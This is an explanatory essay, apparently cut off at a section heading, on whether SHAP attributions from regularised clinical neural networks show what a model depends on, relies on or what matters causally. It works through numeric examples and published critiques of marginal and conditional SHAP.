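# Can feature attributions from regularised neural networks be trusted as explanations of what a clinical model uses?

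## What it means for a model to use a feature, and what a SHAP value measures

A clinical prediction model calculates the probability of an outcome, such as death within 30 days, from a patient's recorded data, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. Many newer models are neural networks, which contain hundreds or thousands of adjustable numbers. Nobody can tell from those numbers why one patient gets a risk of 5% and another a risk of 40%. Researchers therefore often publish feature attributions with the model. For each patient, every input gets a number, which is presented as that input's share in the prediction. The best-known attributions are SHAP values (SHapley Additive exPlanations). *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) adapted them from a rule in game theory for dividing a joint profit among the people who earned it.

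Developers often also regularise these networks. They add a penalty during training that favours small weights or few inputs, partly to avoid fitting noise and partly in the hope of making the model easier to explain. They then publish a bar chart of SHAP values with a sentence about the features the model "uses". Whether that sentence is true depends on what "uses" means. It can mean that the model's output changes with the feature, that the model would be less accurate without it, or that the feature matters to the patient's outcome, and any one of these can be true without the others.

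### A small network that predicts death

An example table has one row per patient and four columns, or features: age in years, raised lactate (L), low blood pressure (D) and serum sodium. L is 1 if the patient's blood lactate is above the laboratory's limit and 0 otherwise, and D is 1 if blood pressure is low and 0 otherwise. Lactate tends to rise when tissues get too little oxygen, so raised lactate with low blood pressure is a familiar sign of shock.

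A neural network with one hidden layer works on a row $x$ in two steps. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the features, adds a constant, and outputs zero if the result is negative. The network's output is then a weighted sum of the hidden units plus a constant:

$$h_k=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_j w_{kj}x_j+b_k\Big),\qquad f(x)=\sum_k a_k h_k+c.$$

The number $f(x)$ is the log-odds of death, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of death. A log-odds of 0 means a probability of one half, and each increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

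Two hidden units are enough for a useful example. Let the first pass age along unchanged, and let the second compute L + D − 1, which is above zero only when the patient has both signs. With output weights of 0.05 and 0.8 and a constant of −3, the network is

$$f=0.05\,(\text{age}-60)+0.8\,LD.$$

Every weight that leaves serum sodium is exactly zero, so sodium is an excluded feature: it stands in the table and has no path to the output. (The numbers are there for easy arithmetic. A 60-year-old with neither sign gets a risk of 50%, far too high for a general ward. Subtracting another 3 from every output would bring that down to about 5% and would change none of the SHAP values below.)

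Nobody sets the weights of a real network by hand. Training searches for weights that make a loss small over $n$ past patients, where $y_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ died and 0 if not:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[-y_i\log p_i-(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]+\lambda\,\Omega(W).$$

The first part is large when the network put a low probability on what happened. For a patient who died, a predicted risk of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a predicted risk of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. The second part is the penalty. $\Omega(W)$ measures the size of the weights, which can be done in several ways (lasso and group lasso are two of them), and the penalty strength $\lambda$ sets how much that size counts relative to the fit. At $\lambda=0$ only the fit matters. At a very large $\lambda$ the network that minimises the total has almost no weights left on its inputs and gives every patient nearly the same risk. Modellers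 choose $\lambda$ themselves and often try a range of values. Bensmail (2026) fitted cancer classifiers at 100 different strengths in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*.

Any column that helps separate the patients who died from those who lived can get a weight, because this loss has no term for causation or clinical plausibility.

### Three meanings of "uses"

In the least demanding sense, a model uses a feature if it depends on it, meaning that the fitted model's output changes when the feature's value changes and the others stay fixed. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) gives an exact condition for the opposite case. One can discard a feature over a set of inputs if any two rows in the set that agree on all the other columns get the same output. By this test the example network depends on age, L and D, but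 not on sodium. The choice of set matters because LD is zero whenever D is zero, so lactate makes no difference to the output among patients with normal blood pressure. Dependence is determined by the formula and the rows one feeds into it, so one can establish it without knowing which patients died.

Measuring reliance requires the patients' outcomes, because a fitted model relies on a feature if it predicts less accurately without that feature's information. A common test is to replace the feature's values with those from other patients, keep the rest of each row, and measure how much the loss rises. A model that relies on a feature also depends on it, since a model whose output never changes with the feature cannot lose accuracy when the values are replaced. But a model can depend on a feature without relying on it. For example, a network trained on too few patients may put a weight on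 the last digit of the hospital number, so that its predictions change with the digit but are no more accurate on new patients.

One of the cleaner measurements of this gap comes from cell biology. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discover, Falsify, Revise*, audited 48 models, all written by AI agents, that predict how cells respond to a chemical compound. They replaced the compound in the input with another one and left everything else alone. In 47 of the 48 models the predictions changed on both of two held-out parts of the data. In only 20 did the replacement raise the prediction error on both parts with an uncertainty interval wholly above zero. So 27 models depended on the compound without firm evidence that the dependence helped them. (Some of the 27 may have gained a little that the intervals were too wide to show.)

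The same group also found a model whose output did not depend on the compound, although it was designed to. On held-out data, its predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.3153, against 0.3142 for a model that never received the compound, and its output did not change at all when they swapped compounds. The layer that should have carried the compound forward multiplied everything by a constant weight. The accuracy figure did not reveal this. These results come from cells, not patients, so the ratio of 20 to 48 should not be applied to mortality models, but the same questions apply in the same order: first whether a path exists from the input to the output, then whether the output changes when the input does, then whether that change improves the prediction.

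The remaining meaning concerns the world outside the computer. Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, wrote a simulation, so they knew what causes the disease in it. Smoking causes hypertension, which causes kidney disease. Diabetes also causes kidney disease, and leads doctors to prescribe insulin. Age raises the risk of kidney disease, and both age and kidney disease raise the chance of a hospital stay. They trained a model based on decision trees on 20,000 simulated hospital patients, with smoking, hypertension, age and insulin as features and diabetes left out. The model predicted well enough, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.80 in 100,000 further patients (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

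Insulin prescription ranked highest by SHAP value, although insulin does not cause kidney disease in the simulation. Smoking, which does, ranked last because it adds little to the prediction once the model has blood pressure. Higher age lowered the predicted risk, although it raises the true risk. This happened because the data included only hospital patients, and the younger ones were more often there for kidney problems. The SHAP values may describe the model correctly, but a doctor who stopped insulin because of them would harm patients without preventing kidney disease. Carriero and colleagues conclude that methods like SHAP describe the patterns a model has learned and do not reveal causes, and that the same is true of models simple enough to read directly.

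We therefore can't infer a feature's importance in the patient from either of the other two, or infer either of them from it. Sodium may matter a great deal to a patient even if the example network doesn't use it to compute that patient's risk.

### Faithful is one thing, plausible another

An attribution is faithful if it agrees with the fitted model's actual dependence, and plausible if it convinces the person who looks at it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper about models that process text, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urge researchers to evaluate the two separately and to keep human judgement out of the evaluation of faithfulness. They argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation matches it would not need the explanation. Clinicians' approval of an attribution is therefore a measure of its plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg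 think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, because people act on it. Their example is a judge who sees a convincing explanation of a reoffending score and assumes it describes how the model reached that score.

*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, makes the same distinction for medical devices and calls faithfulness "fidelity". Its example of a plausible attribution is a heart disease model with high blood pressure and cholesterol at the top of the list. A cardiologist would find that list plausible however the model used the two features. Its opposite example is an image classifier that tells sick patients from healthy ones by patient information in the background of the picture. An explanation that highlights the background is correct, but it looks implausible because a clinician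 would expect it to highlight the tumour. This second example reveals a problem with the paper's recommended order of testing, in which an explanation method has to show plausibility before anyone examines its fidelity. A method that correctly exposed a flawed classifier could be rejected as implausible before its fidelity was tested.

Lundberg and Lee tested SHAP partly against human judgement. They asked participants to divide the credit for a sickness score between fever and cough, and found that SHAP matched the most common answer much better than other methods did. Jacovi and Goldberg name the paper among those that conflate plausibility with faithfulness. That seems a little harsh, because the participants knew the whole rule behind the score. But no clinician knows the whole rule inside a network, so the agreement in that study doesn't support checking SHAP values for a network against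 medical knowledge.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. A few numbers cannot reproduce a whole network, so every attribution loses something. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for measuring how faithful an explanation is, for a given model and kind of input, rather than judging it faithful or not. Several such measures exist, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reports that they can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. A claim of faithfulness is therefore incomplete without the measure used. One measure compares the attributions with how the output changes when the input is perturbed. Another tests whether the selected inputs are enough for the prediction on their own, and a third tests how far the prediction falls without them.

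*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) examines a clinical system in which a language model describes the attributions in words. These descriptions may not match the attributions, even if the attributions are correct.

### The Shapley formula, and what "absent" means for a laboratory value

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, introduce the arithmetic with a company. Let $v(S)$ be the profit on a day when the group $S$ of employees comes to work. The Shapley value of employee $i$ is the amount that $i$ adds to the profit, averaged over all the groups that $i$ might join:

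$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq\{1,\dots,d\}\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the chance that exactly the group $S$ is already there when $i$ arrives, if the $d$ employees arrive in random order. There is a strong case that the formula is fair, because no other rule satisfies all four of the conditions restated in *Fair Feature Attribution for Multi-Output Prediction* (Biccari, Ibáñez de Opakua and colleagues, 2026): the shares add up to the total (efficiency), players with identical contributions get identical shares (symmetry), a player who never adds anything gets nothing (the dummy condition), and when two games are added together, each player's shares add too (additivity).

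These four conditions apply to games, and a neural network is not a game. They don't specify how to define $v(S)$ when the "employees" are features such as age and lactate, so somebody has to decide. The features in $S$ can take the patient's own values, but the absent features are harder to handle. Most models need a number for every feature, as *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) points out, so we can't simply leave lactate blank.

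Zero is usually a bad filler value. No living patient has a lactate concentration of zero, and in the example L = 0 means "normal" rather than "unknown". Chen and colleagues show how arbitrary the choice of zero can be, using a linear model that includes gender. If the table codes male as 0, a man's gender gets an attribution of 0, but if it codes male as 1, the same man's gender gets −10 under an equivalent model.

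Marginal SHAP, the version in most common use, takes the fillers from other patients:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big]\approx\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{b\in E}f(x_S,b_{\bar S}).$$

Here $E$ is the background sample, a set of patients from the training or test data, and $\bar S$ stands for the absent features. To get the output "without lactate" in marginal SHAP, the software copies the patient's row and replaces the lactate value with that of each background patient in turn, regardless of the patient's other features. It runs the network on each altered row and averages the outputs. An absent lactate in this sense is different from one that the laboratory never measured. A missing result can itself be informative, since doctors order the test when they are worried.

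Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend this choice with a causal argument. A network's inputs cause its output, whatever the causal relations in the patient. The effect of some inputs can therefore be measured by setting their values and letting the others vary as they usually do, which is what averaging over background patients does. This intervention changes only the network's inputs, so it supports no claim about the patient's body. It can also create combinations of input values that no real patient would have, as *From Abstract to Actionable* (2025) notes. Conditional SHAP keeps the combinations realistic by filling in values that are likely given the known ones, but it may attribute influence to a feature that has no effect on the output, according to *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance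 measures* (2020).

### One patient, step by step

Suppose that 20% of the patients in the background sample have raised lactate, 30% have low blood pressure, these two signs are independent, and the mean age is 60. The patient is 80 years old and has both signs. The network's output is 0.05 × 20 + 0.8 = 1.8. The average output over the background sample is 0 for the age term plus 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.048 for the term that combines the two signs. SHAP values divide the difference, 1.8 − 0.048 = 1.752, among the features.

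Additivity lets us treat the two terms of the formula separately. The age term is linear, and Lundberg and Lee show that the Shapley value for a linear term is the weight times the distance from the mean. Age therefore has a Shapley value of 0.05 × (80 − 60) = 1.0. Sodium never changes any output, so its value is 0.

For the product of L and D there are four cases:

| Features present | Average of 0.8LD |
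|---|---|
| neither | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.048 |
| L only | 0.8 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.24 |
| D only | 0.8 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.16 |
| both | 0.8 × 1 × 1 = 0.8 |

If lactate (L) is added before blood pressure (D), it raises the average from 0.048 to 0.24, a gain of 0.192. If it is added after blood pressure, it raises the average from 0.16 to 0.8, a gain of 0.64. Age doesn't change these gains, because it adds the same amount before and after. Both orders are equally likely, so L gets (0.192 + 0.64)/2 = 0.416. The two gains for D are 0.112 and 0.56, with a mean of 0.336. Including 1.0 for age, the SHAP values sum to 1.0 + 0.416 + 0.336 = 1.752, which equals the prediction minus the average prediction.

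L gets a larger share than D even though the formula treats them alike. This is because raised lactate is rarer than low blood pressure in this sample, so a patient who has it is further from the average. Janzing and colleagues discuss the same effect in a sum of two features and don't consider it a flaw. In their view, if the task is to explain why an output differs from the average, the more unusual value should get the larger share.

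A feature's SHAP value need not match how much the output would change if that feature changed. If the patient's lactate returned to normal, the output would fall by 0.8, and it would fall by the same amount if only the blood pressure recovered, but 0.8 does not appear among the SHAP values. For a 60-year-old with raised lactate and normal blood pressure, the output is 0 whether L is 1 or 0. L still gets a SHAP value of +0.096, because raised lactate would increase the expected output if the blood pressure were unknown, and D gets −0.144. One number per feature suits a model whose features contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg identify this independence as an assumption behind all such scores, though not one they necessarily endorse, and the product LD violates it.

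The comparison group matters just as much. Suppose we keep the same network and compute the first patient's values against a background sample of patients who all have low blood pressure. The average output from the LD term is then 0.16, lactate gets 0.64, and low blood pressure gets nothing because everybody in the sample has it. Chen and colleagues treat this as a choice of scientific question, such as whether to ask why an older man's risk is high relative to everybody or relative to other older men.

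### How KernelSHAP and DeepExplainer estimate the values

A table with 30 columns has $2^{30}$ subsets of features, a little over a billion, so for real networks software estimates the sum.

KernelSHAP uses only the network's outputs. It draws some of the subsets at random, computes $v(S)$ for each with the background sample, and fits a weighted linear regression that predicts $v(S)$ from zeros and ones marking which features are absent or present. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression coefficients are the Shapley values if a subset of $s$ out of $M$ features has the weight $(M-1)/\big[\binom{M}{s}s(M-s)\big]$. The empty and full subsets then have infinite weight, which forces the coefficients to add up to $v$ of the full set minus $v$ of the empty set. With 1,000 subsets and 100 background patients, one explanation takes 100,000 runs of the network. Because the subsets are drawn at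 random, a second run gives slightly different values. Drawing more subsets reduces this error.

DeepExplainer, the implementation of Deep SHAP in the common *shap* package, uses the network's internal values to compare the patient with one background patient at a time. At each hidden unit, it divides the change in the unit's output by the change in its input. It multiplies these ratios backwards from the network's output to the features, then averages the results over the background sample. This is much faster, and it gives the same answer every time for a fixed background sample. But Chen and colleagues class the method as biased, meaning that its answer can be wrong in a way that more computation does not fix.

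The example network shows both outcomes. For the 80-year-old with both signs the backward pass gives 0.416 and 0.336, exactly right. For the 60-year-old with raised lactate and normal blood pressure it gives 0 for L and −0.048 for D, where the exact values are 0.096 and −0.144. The discrepancy comes from the background patients who have low blood pressure and normal lactate. The second hidden unit computes L + D − 1, which is 0 for them and 0 for the patient, so the backward pass finds no change to share out. The Shapley formula also tries the mixed row with L = D = 1, and there the unit switches on. Both pairs of values add up to −0.048, so the usual check, that the attributions sum to the prediction minus the average, does not catch the error. (A third estimator for networks, expected gradients, averages the network's slopes between background patients and the patient, and matters mainly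 for penalties on the attributions themselves.)

### From single patients to a ranking

Papers usually take the absolute value of each SHAP value, average these over patients, and rank features by the result. They rarely report SHAP values for individual patients. If the signs were kept, positive and negative values would cancel. In the example, the signed values for lactate average exactly zero.

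| L | D | Share of patients | SHAP value of L | SHAP value of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6% | 0.416 | 0.336 |
| 1 | 0 | 14% | 0.096 | −0.144 |
| 0 | 1 | 24% | −0.104 | 0.056 |
| 0 | 0 | 56% | −0.024 | −0.024 |

The mean absolute SHAP values, weighted by the shares of patients, are 0.077 for lactate (L) and 0.067 for blood pressure (D). If patients' ages differ from the mean by 12 years on average, age scores 0.05 × 12 = 0.6, and sodium scores 0. The ranking is therefore age, lactate, blood pressure, sodium, with age scoring nearly eight times as high as lactate. That ratio is misleading for the 6% of patients who have both signs, because the combination adds 0.8 to their log-odds, as much as 16 years of age. This effect is small in the average because the term adds nothing to the output for the other 94%. A feature can rank low because the model hardly responds to it, or because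 the model responds strongly to something rare.

This calculation does not use the outcomes $y$. One could compute the whole ranking for a set of patients without knowing which of them died, so the ranking cannot show by itself that the model's accuracy relies on the top-ranked features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite examples from several sciences of researchers who nevertheless sort, select and interpret features in this way. Many drop the lowest-ranked features, assuming that a small average share means the model hardly depends on them.

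## How SHAP scores can misstate what the model depends on

A SHAP score near zero often means that the model's output hardly changes with the feature, in which case the feature is safe to drop. But a SHAP value averages the changes in output from adding the feature to many subsets of the other features, so it can also be zero because positive and negative changes cancel.

### A feature the model depends on can score zero

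Even with ordinary data, a feature can get a SHAP value of zero for a patient whose output depends on it. *Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context* (Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) gives a model whose output is $3x_2$ if $x_1$ is above 1 and $-x_2$ otherwise. Suppose $x_1$ is above 1 in half the patients and independent of $x_2$, and a patient has $x_1=0.5$. With $x_1$ known, the output falls by 1 for each unit of $x_2$. With $x_1$ unknown, it rises by 1 per unit on average, because half the background patients contribute +3 and the other half −1. SHAP averages these two effects, which cancel, so $x_2$ gets a value of zero for this patient whatever its level. A ranking across all patients would still show $x_2$, because its SHAP value in patients with $x_1$ above 1 is twice the difference between $x_2$ and its mean.

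If features are correlated, the score can be zero for every patient. Suppose two laboratory tests are always both normal (0) or both raised (1), equally often, and a network gives these outputs:

| First test | Second test | Share of patients | Output | SHAP value of first test | SHAP value of second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | none | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
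| 1 | 0 | none | −0.5 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

The average output over real patients is 0.5. To score the first test for a patient with both tests raised, the software adds the tests in each order. When the first test is added first, the software sets it to 1 and takes the second test's values from the background patients. Half of these altered rows give −0.5 and half give 1, so the average output falls from 0.5 to 0.25. When the first test is added second, the average rises from 0.75 to 1. The first test's SHAP score is the mean of these two changes, −0.25 and +0.25, which is zero. Yet changing that test alone moves the output by 0.5 in every patient, from 1 to 0.5 if both tests are raised and from 0 to −0.5 if both are normal.

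No real patient has one raised test and one normal one, so the hospital could delete the first column, use the second test as the output, and get the same number for everybody. Over the real patients, the first test therefore meets the previous section's condition for discarding a feature. The zero score does harm only when mixed results start to appear, for example because one of the two analysers drifts.

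Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a stronger example, to which this reply doesn't apply. Their data lie on a ring in the plane. Their function gives different outputs to points on the ring that share a value of feature 2 but differ in feature 1, so deleting feature 1 would change the outputs for real data. Even so, the marginal SHAP value of feature 1 is zero at every point on the ring. They found the function with a linear program, choosing its outputs away from the ring, where there are no data, so that the gains from adding feature 1 cancel at each point on the ring.

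Their remedy starts from the extended support, their term for the set of all combinations of values that the columns can take separately. For the two tests, this is all four rows of the table. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that one can discard a feature over the extended support if and only if its SHAP value is zero at every point there. In the table, the two values of −0.25 in the impossible rows show the dependence.

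The proof uses the fact that a feature's SHAP value is a difference, A − B. A is the model's expected output averaged over the subsets that include the feature, and B is the same average over the subsets without it. B does not depend on the feature, so if the SHAP value is zero everywhere, A does not depend on it either. The hard part is showing that the same is then true of the model. This follows because the step from the model to A can be reversed, and reversing it does not reintroduce any dependence on the feature.

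An analyst can shuffle each column of the patient table independently, run KernelSHAP on the shuffled table and average the absolute SHAP values without changing the software. For the two tests, shuffling makes the four combinations of results about equally common, and the mean absolute SHAP value of the first test rises from 0 to 0.125, compared with 0.5 for the second.

Small scores are harder to interpret than exact zeros. For a model with outputs between 0 and 1 and $d$ features, Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that if the shuffled score is at most $\varepsilon$, some function that doesn't use the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below $d^2\varepsilon$. With 30 features and a score of 0.001, that bound is 0.9, which is uninformative because a function that always outputs 0.5 has an error of at most 0.25. To guarantee an error below 0.01 (a typical discrepancy of 10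 percentage points), the score would have to be about 0.00001. Many features with low scores can probably be ignored safely, but this worst-case bound doesn't prove it.

The error in the bound is also an average over shuffled rows. If ten yes/no tests always agree, real patients occupy only 2 of the 1,024 combinations that shuffling produces, so a large error on every real patient would barely raise the average. The KernelSHAP version of the theorem has the same structure, with an added term for sampling error, and doesn't require KernelSHAP to be close to the true SHAP values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for discarding features, and offer the shuffle to people who will use SHAP anyway.

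The ring and two-test examples were constructed deliberately, and neither shows that a trained clinical network has ever hidden a feature so completely. But the training loss is computed only on real patients, so training does little to control the model's outputs for combinations of values that don't occur. Partial cancellation between two closely correlated blood tests would therefore not be surprising. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point to 2020 work by Slack and co-authors, who deliberately used such unrealistic combinations to make an unfair algorithm look fair.

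### A feature the model ignores can get credit

Exact marginal SHAP gives a score of zero to any feature that never changes the model's output, because every gain averaged into the score is zero. Conditional SHAP can give such a feature a nonzero score.

Take the model $f=x_1$, which ignores $x_2$. Let both features be normally distributed with mean 0, standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and consider a patient with $x_1=x_2=1$. With neither feature known, the expected output is 0. With only $x_1$ known, it is 1. With only $x_2$ known, it is 0.8, because patients with $x_2=1$ have an average $x_1$ of 0.8. The conditional SHAP values are therefore

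$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\big[(1-0)+(1-0.8)\big]=0.6,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12\big[(0.8-0)+(1-1)\big]=0.4.$$

Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, and the two features are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.8. For a patient with $x_1 = 1$, marginal SHAP gives $x_1$ a value of 1 and $x_2$ a value of 0. Conditional SHAP gives $x_2$ false credit because $x_2$ helps predict $x_1$. This credit remains when features are ranked by their mean absolute value across patients, which is about 0.58 for $x_1$ and 0.32 for $x_2$.

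*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example of this. The paper used data on 25,535 people from the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey to predict death within five years. Its linear model used age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Marginal SHAP gave body mass index no credit. When body mass index was included in the list of features to explain, conditional SHAP gave it credit because it correlates with the other features, and their relative importance fell. A blog post, *AI explainability in clinical settings needs work*, presents this as a failure of SHAP in general, although marginal SHAP was correct.

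Conditional SHAP can also hide a feature that the model uses. In *Rational Shapley Values* (2021), a linear model predicts the progression of diabetes in 442 patients. Total cholesterol gets fairly large marginal values but conditional values close to zero, because it is closely correlated with the other cholesterol measurements.

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP depends on whether the attribution should be true to the model or true to the data, and they give an example of each. Their example for being true to the model is a logistic regression that predicts loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and replaced the top features one after another with their averages. The predicted log-odds of default fell much further with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This test almost favours marginal SHAP by construction,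 because replacing a feature with its mean in a linear model changes the output by exactly the size of its marginal SHAP value.

In one study, researchers used gene activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso model and ranked the genes by mean absolute SHAP. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than interventional SHAP did. The lasso tends to pick a few genes from a correlated group, so it can give a causal gene zero weight, and conditional SHAP still credits that gene through its correlated neighbours. This helps a biologist choose which genes to test next, because it points to genes that matter in the patient. But it misstates what the model depends on, since a gene with zero weight has no effect on the model's output.

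The slogan slightly oversimplifies both methods, as Ter-Minassian and colleagues point out. Marginal SHAP also reflects the data, which is why raised lactate got a larger share than low blood pressure in the previous section, although the formula treats them alike. Conditional SHAP explains a model's output, so its scores can't be relied on to reveal a relationship in the data that the model has missed.

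They also describe a model that recommends treatment to men and to nobody else, in a population where men are more often eligible for surgery. To put numbers on it, say half the patients are men and 80% of the eligible patients are men. For an eligible man, marginal SHAP gives 0.5 to sex and 0 to eligibility. Conditional SHAP gives 0.35 and 0.15. Part of the effect of sex now appears as a medical reason, and the model looks fairer than it is. (Chen and colleagues see a use for the same behaviour. If developers have removed a sensitive feature and the model reconstructs it from other columns, conditional SHAP can expose this.)

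Three models based on the two laboratory tests give the same output for every real patient. One outputs the first test, one outputs the second, and the third is the network in the table. For a patient with both tests raised, conditional SHAP gives each test 0.25 in all three models, so its values do not distinguish the models. Marginal SHAP gives the whole 0.5 to the test the model outputs in the two simple models, but it gives the network the same values as the model that uses only the second test.

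Conditional SHAP is also harder to compute, because it requires an estimate of how the features vary together. Chen and colleagues assumed a multivariate normal distribution, and a poor estimate would add errors unrelated to the model. Marginal SHAP is the better choice for finding what a fitted network depends on, though a score of zero on real patients is weaker evidence than it looks that the network doesn't use a feature.

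### Relevant features with a score of zero

Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues, who work in formal logic, make a more radical objection. They argue that SHAP values can mislead even when they are computed exactly and the features are independent, which makes marginal and conditional SHAP agree.

They judge SHAP scores against a definition of relevance. A set of a patient's features is sufficient if fixing those features at their actual values keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is an abductive explanation if removing any feature would make it insufficient, and a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation. For a numerical output, one has to choose a tolerance $\delta$, and changes up to $\delta$ count as no change.

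Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, apply this to a small regression tree with two yes/no features, with all four combinations equally common. They compute the SHAP values for the row (1, 1), and the same formula gives the rest:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output | SHAP value of feature 1 | SHAP value of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
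| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 |

In the row (1, 1), fixing feature 1 guarantees an output of 1, so feature 1 is relevant and feature 2 is not. Yet feature 1 has a SHAP value of 0 and feature 2 has 0.25.

The problem also occurs in models other than trees, and Létoffé and colleagues give an example with continuous inputs and a continuous output in which the relevant feature gets a score of 0 and the irrelevant one 0.5. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for some classifiers, an irrelevant feature has a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one. How misleading the scores are varies from case to case. On the parity5+5 dataset, where all features but one are relevant, *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) finds that the irrelevant feature scores below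 several of the others.

The mathematics is right, but a model can still use a feature that is "irrelevant" in this sense. Feature 2 makes no difference when feature 1 is 1, but it moves the output by 2 when feature 1 is 0, so the model depends on it. Feature 2 gets credit in the row (1, 1) because SHAP compares that row with an average over rows in which feature 1 may be 0. Lactate got +0.096 in a patient with normal blood pressure in the previous section for the same reason. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) quotes an earlier claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. The Shapley formula guarantees this only for a feature that adds nothing to any subset, which is a stricter condition than making no difference to this patient's prediction. On the wider debate, Ter-Minassian and colleagues similarly think that the trouble comes mostly from misreading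 Shapley values, and that the values themselves are not inadequate.

The zero for feature 1 is harder to defend, since changing that feature would raise the output from 1 to 1.5. But this zero affects the explanation of single patients more than the ranking. The mean absolute SHAP values over the four rows are 0.25 and 0.5, so a reader of the ranking would not conclude that the model ignores feature 1. With independent features, the real data already fill the extended support, so by the theorem of Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the SHAP value of feature 1 cannot be zero in all four rows.

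The critics have also proposed corrected scores. In *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) keep the Shapley formula but give a subset of features the value 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 if it is not. In the row (1, 1), feature 1 then gets a score of 1 and feature 2 gets 0. They prove that a corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

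A variant that needs less computation runs the ordinary SHAP software on a yes/no indicator of whether the prediction stays the same. In a test on six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs between them, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and the variant did so for none. The trees came from an earlier paper's case studies of misleading scores, so 43 out of 112 is not an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary models. The variant is also not guaranteed to avoid the error.

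Corrected scores suit a classifier better than a risk model. In the previous section, the model's output was 1.8 for an 80-year-old with raised lactate and low blood pressure. If the prediction is "more likely to die than not" (log-odds above 0), age alone guarantees it. Age therefore scores 1, and lactate and blood pressure score 0, although together they add 0.8 to the log-odds. If any change of more than 0.5 in the log-odds counts as a different prediction, all three features are needed to guarantee the prediction, so each scores one third. Neither set of scores reflects how strongly the output changes with each feature.

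These scores are also NP-hard to compute exactly (no known algorithm is fast on all cases), even for some classifiers whose ordinary SHAP values are quick to compute. The group's tool, nuSHAP, therefore approximates the scores by sampling, and for complex models it checks sufficiency only against a sample of rows. This check can be too easy to pass when features are finely measured. If no other row in the sample has a patient's exact weight, the check counts weight alone as sufficient.

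Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using an overlap measure from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to the top ranks. They report essentially no correlation, which slightly overstates the difference. Mean overlap ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on the iris flower dataset, and was at least 0.5 on three datasets. Low overlap shows that the two scores measure different things, but not which one a clinician needs.

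### What the impossibility theorems rule out

More generally, a SHAP value may not predict how the model's output changes when the feature changes. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) study attribution methods that satisfy efficiency and additivity, two of the Shapley conditions from the previous section. They assume that the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet. They prove that using these attributions to infer the model's behaviour, such as whether the output rises or falls with a small change in a feature, can then do no better than random guessing.

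If a model has only one feature, that feature's SHAP value for a patient is the model's output for that patient minus its average output. Two such models can have the same average output and the same output for the patient, and therefore the same SHAP value, even though a small increase in the feature would raise the patient's output in one model and lower it in the other.

This problem arises only if the model can be nonlinear. In a linear model, the SHAP value is the weight times the patient's distance above or below the mean. Dividing by that distance gives the weight, and so the direction of the effect, for any patient who is not exactly at the mean. The theorems cover the worst case over a class of models. They show that attributions alone can't guarantee a correct answer, but they don't imply that SHAP is no better than guessing on a typical clinical network. Someone who can run the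 network can change the feature and see how the output changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly in this way, by defining the task first and then evaluating the model repeatedly for it.

### How settings and coding move the numbers

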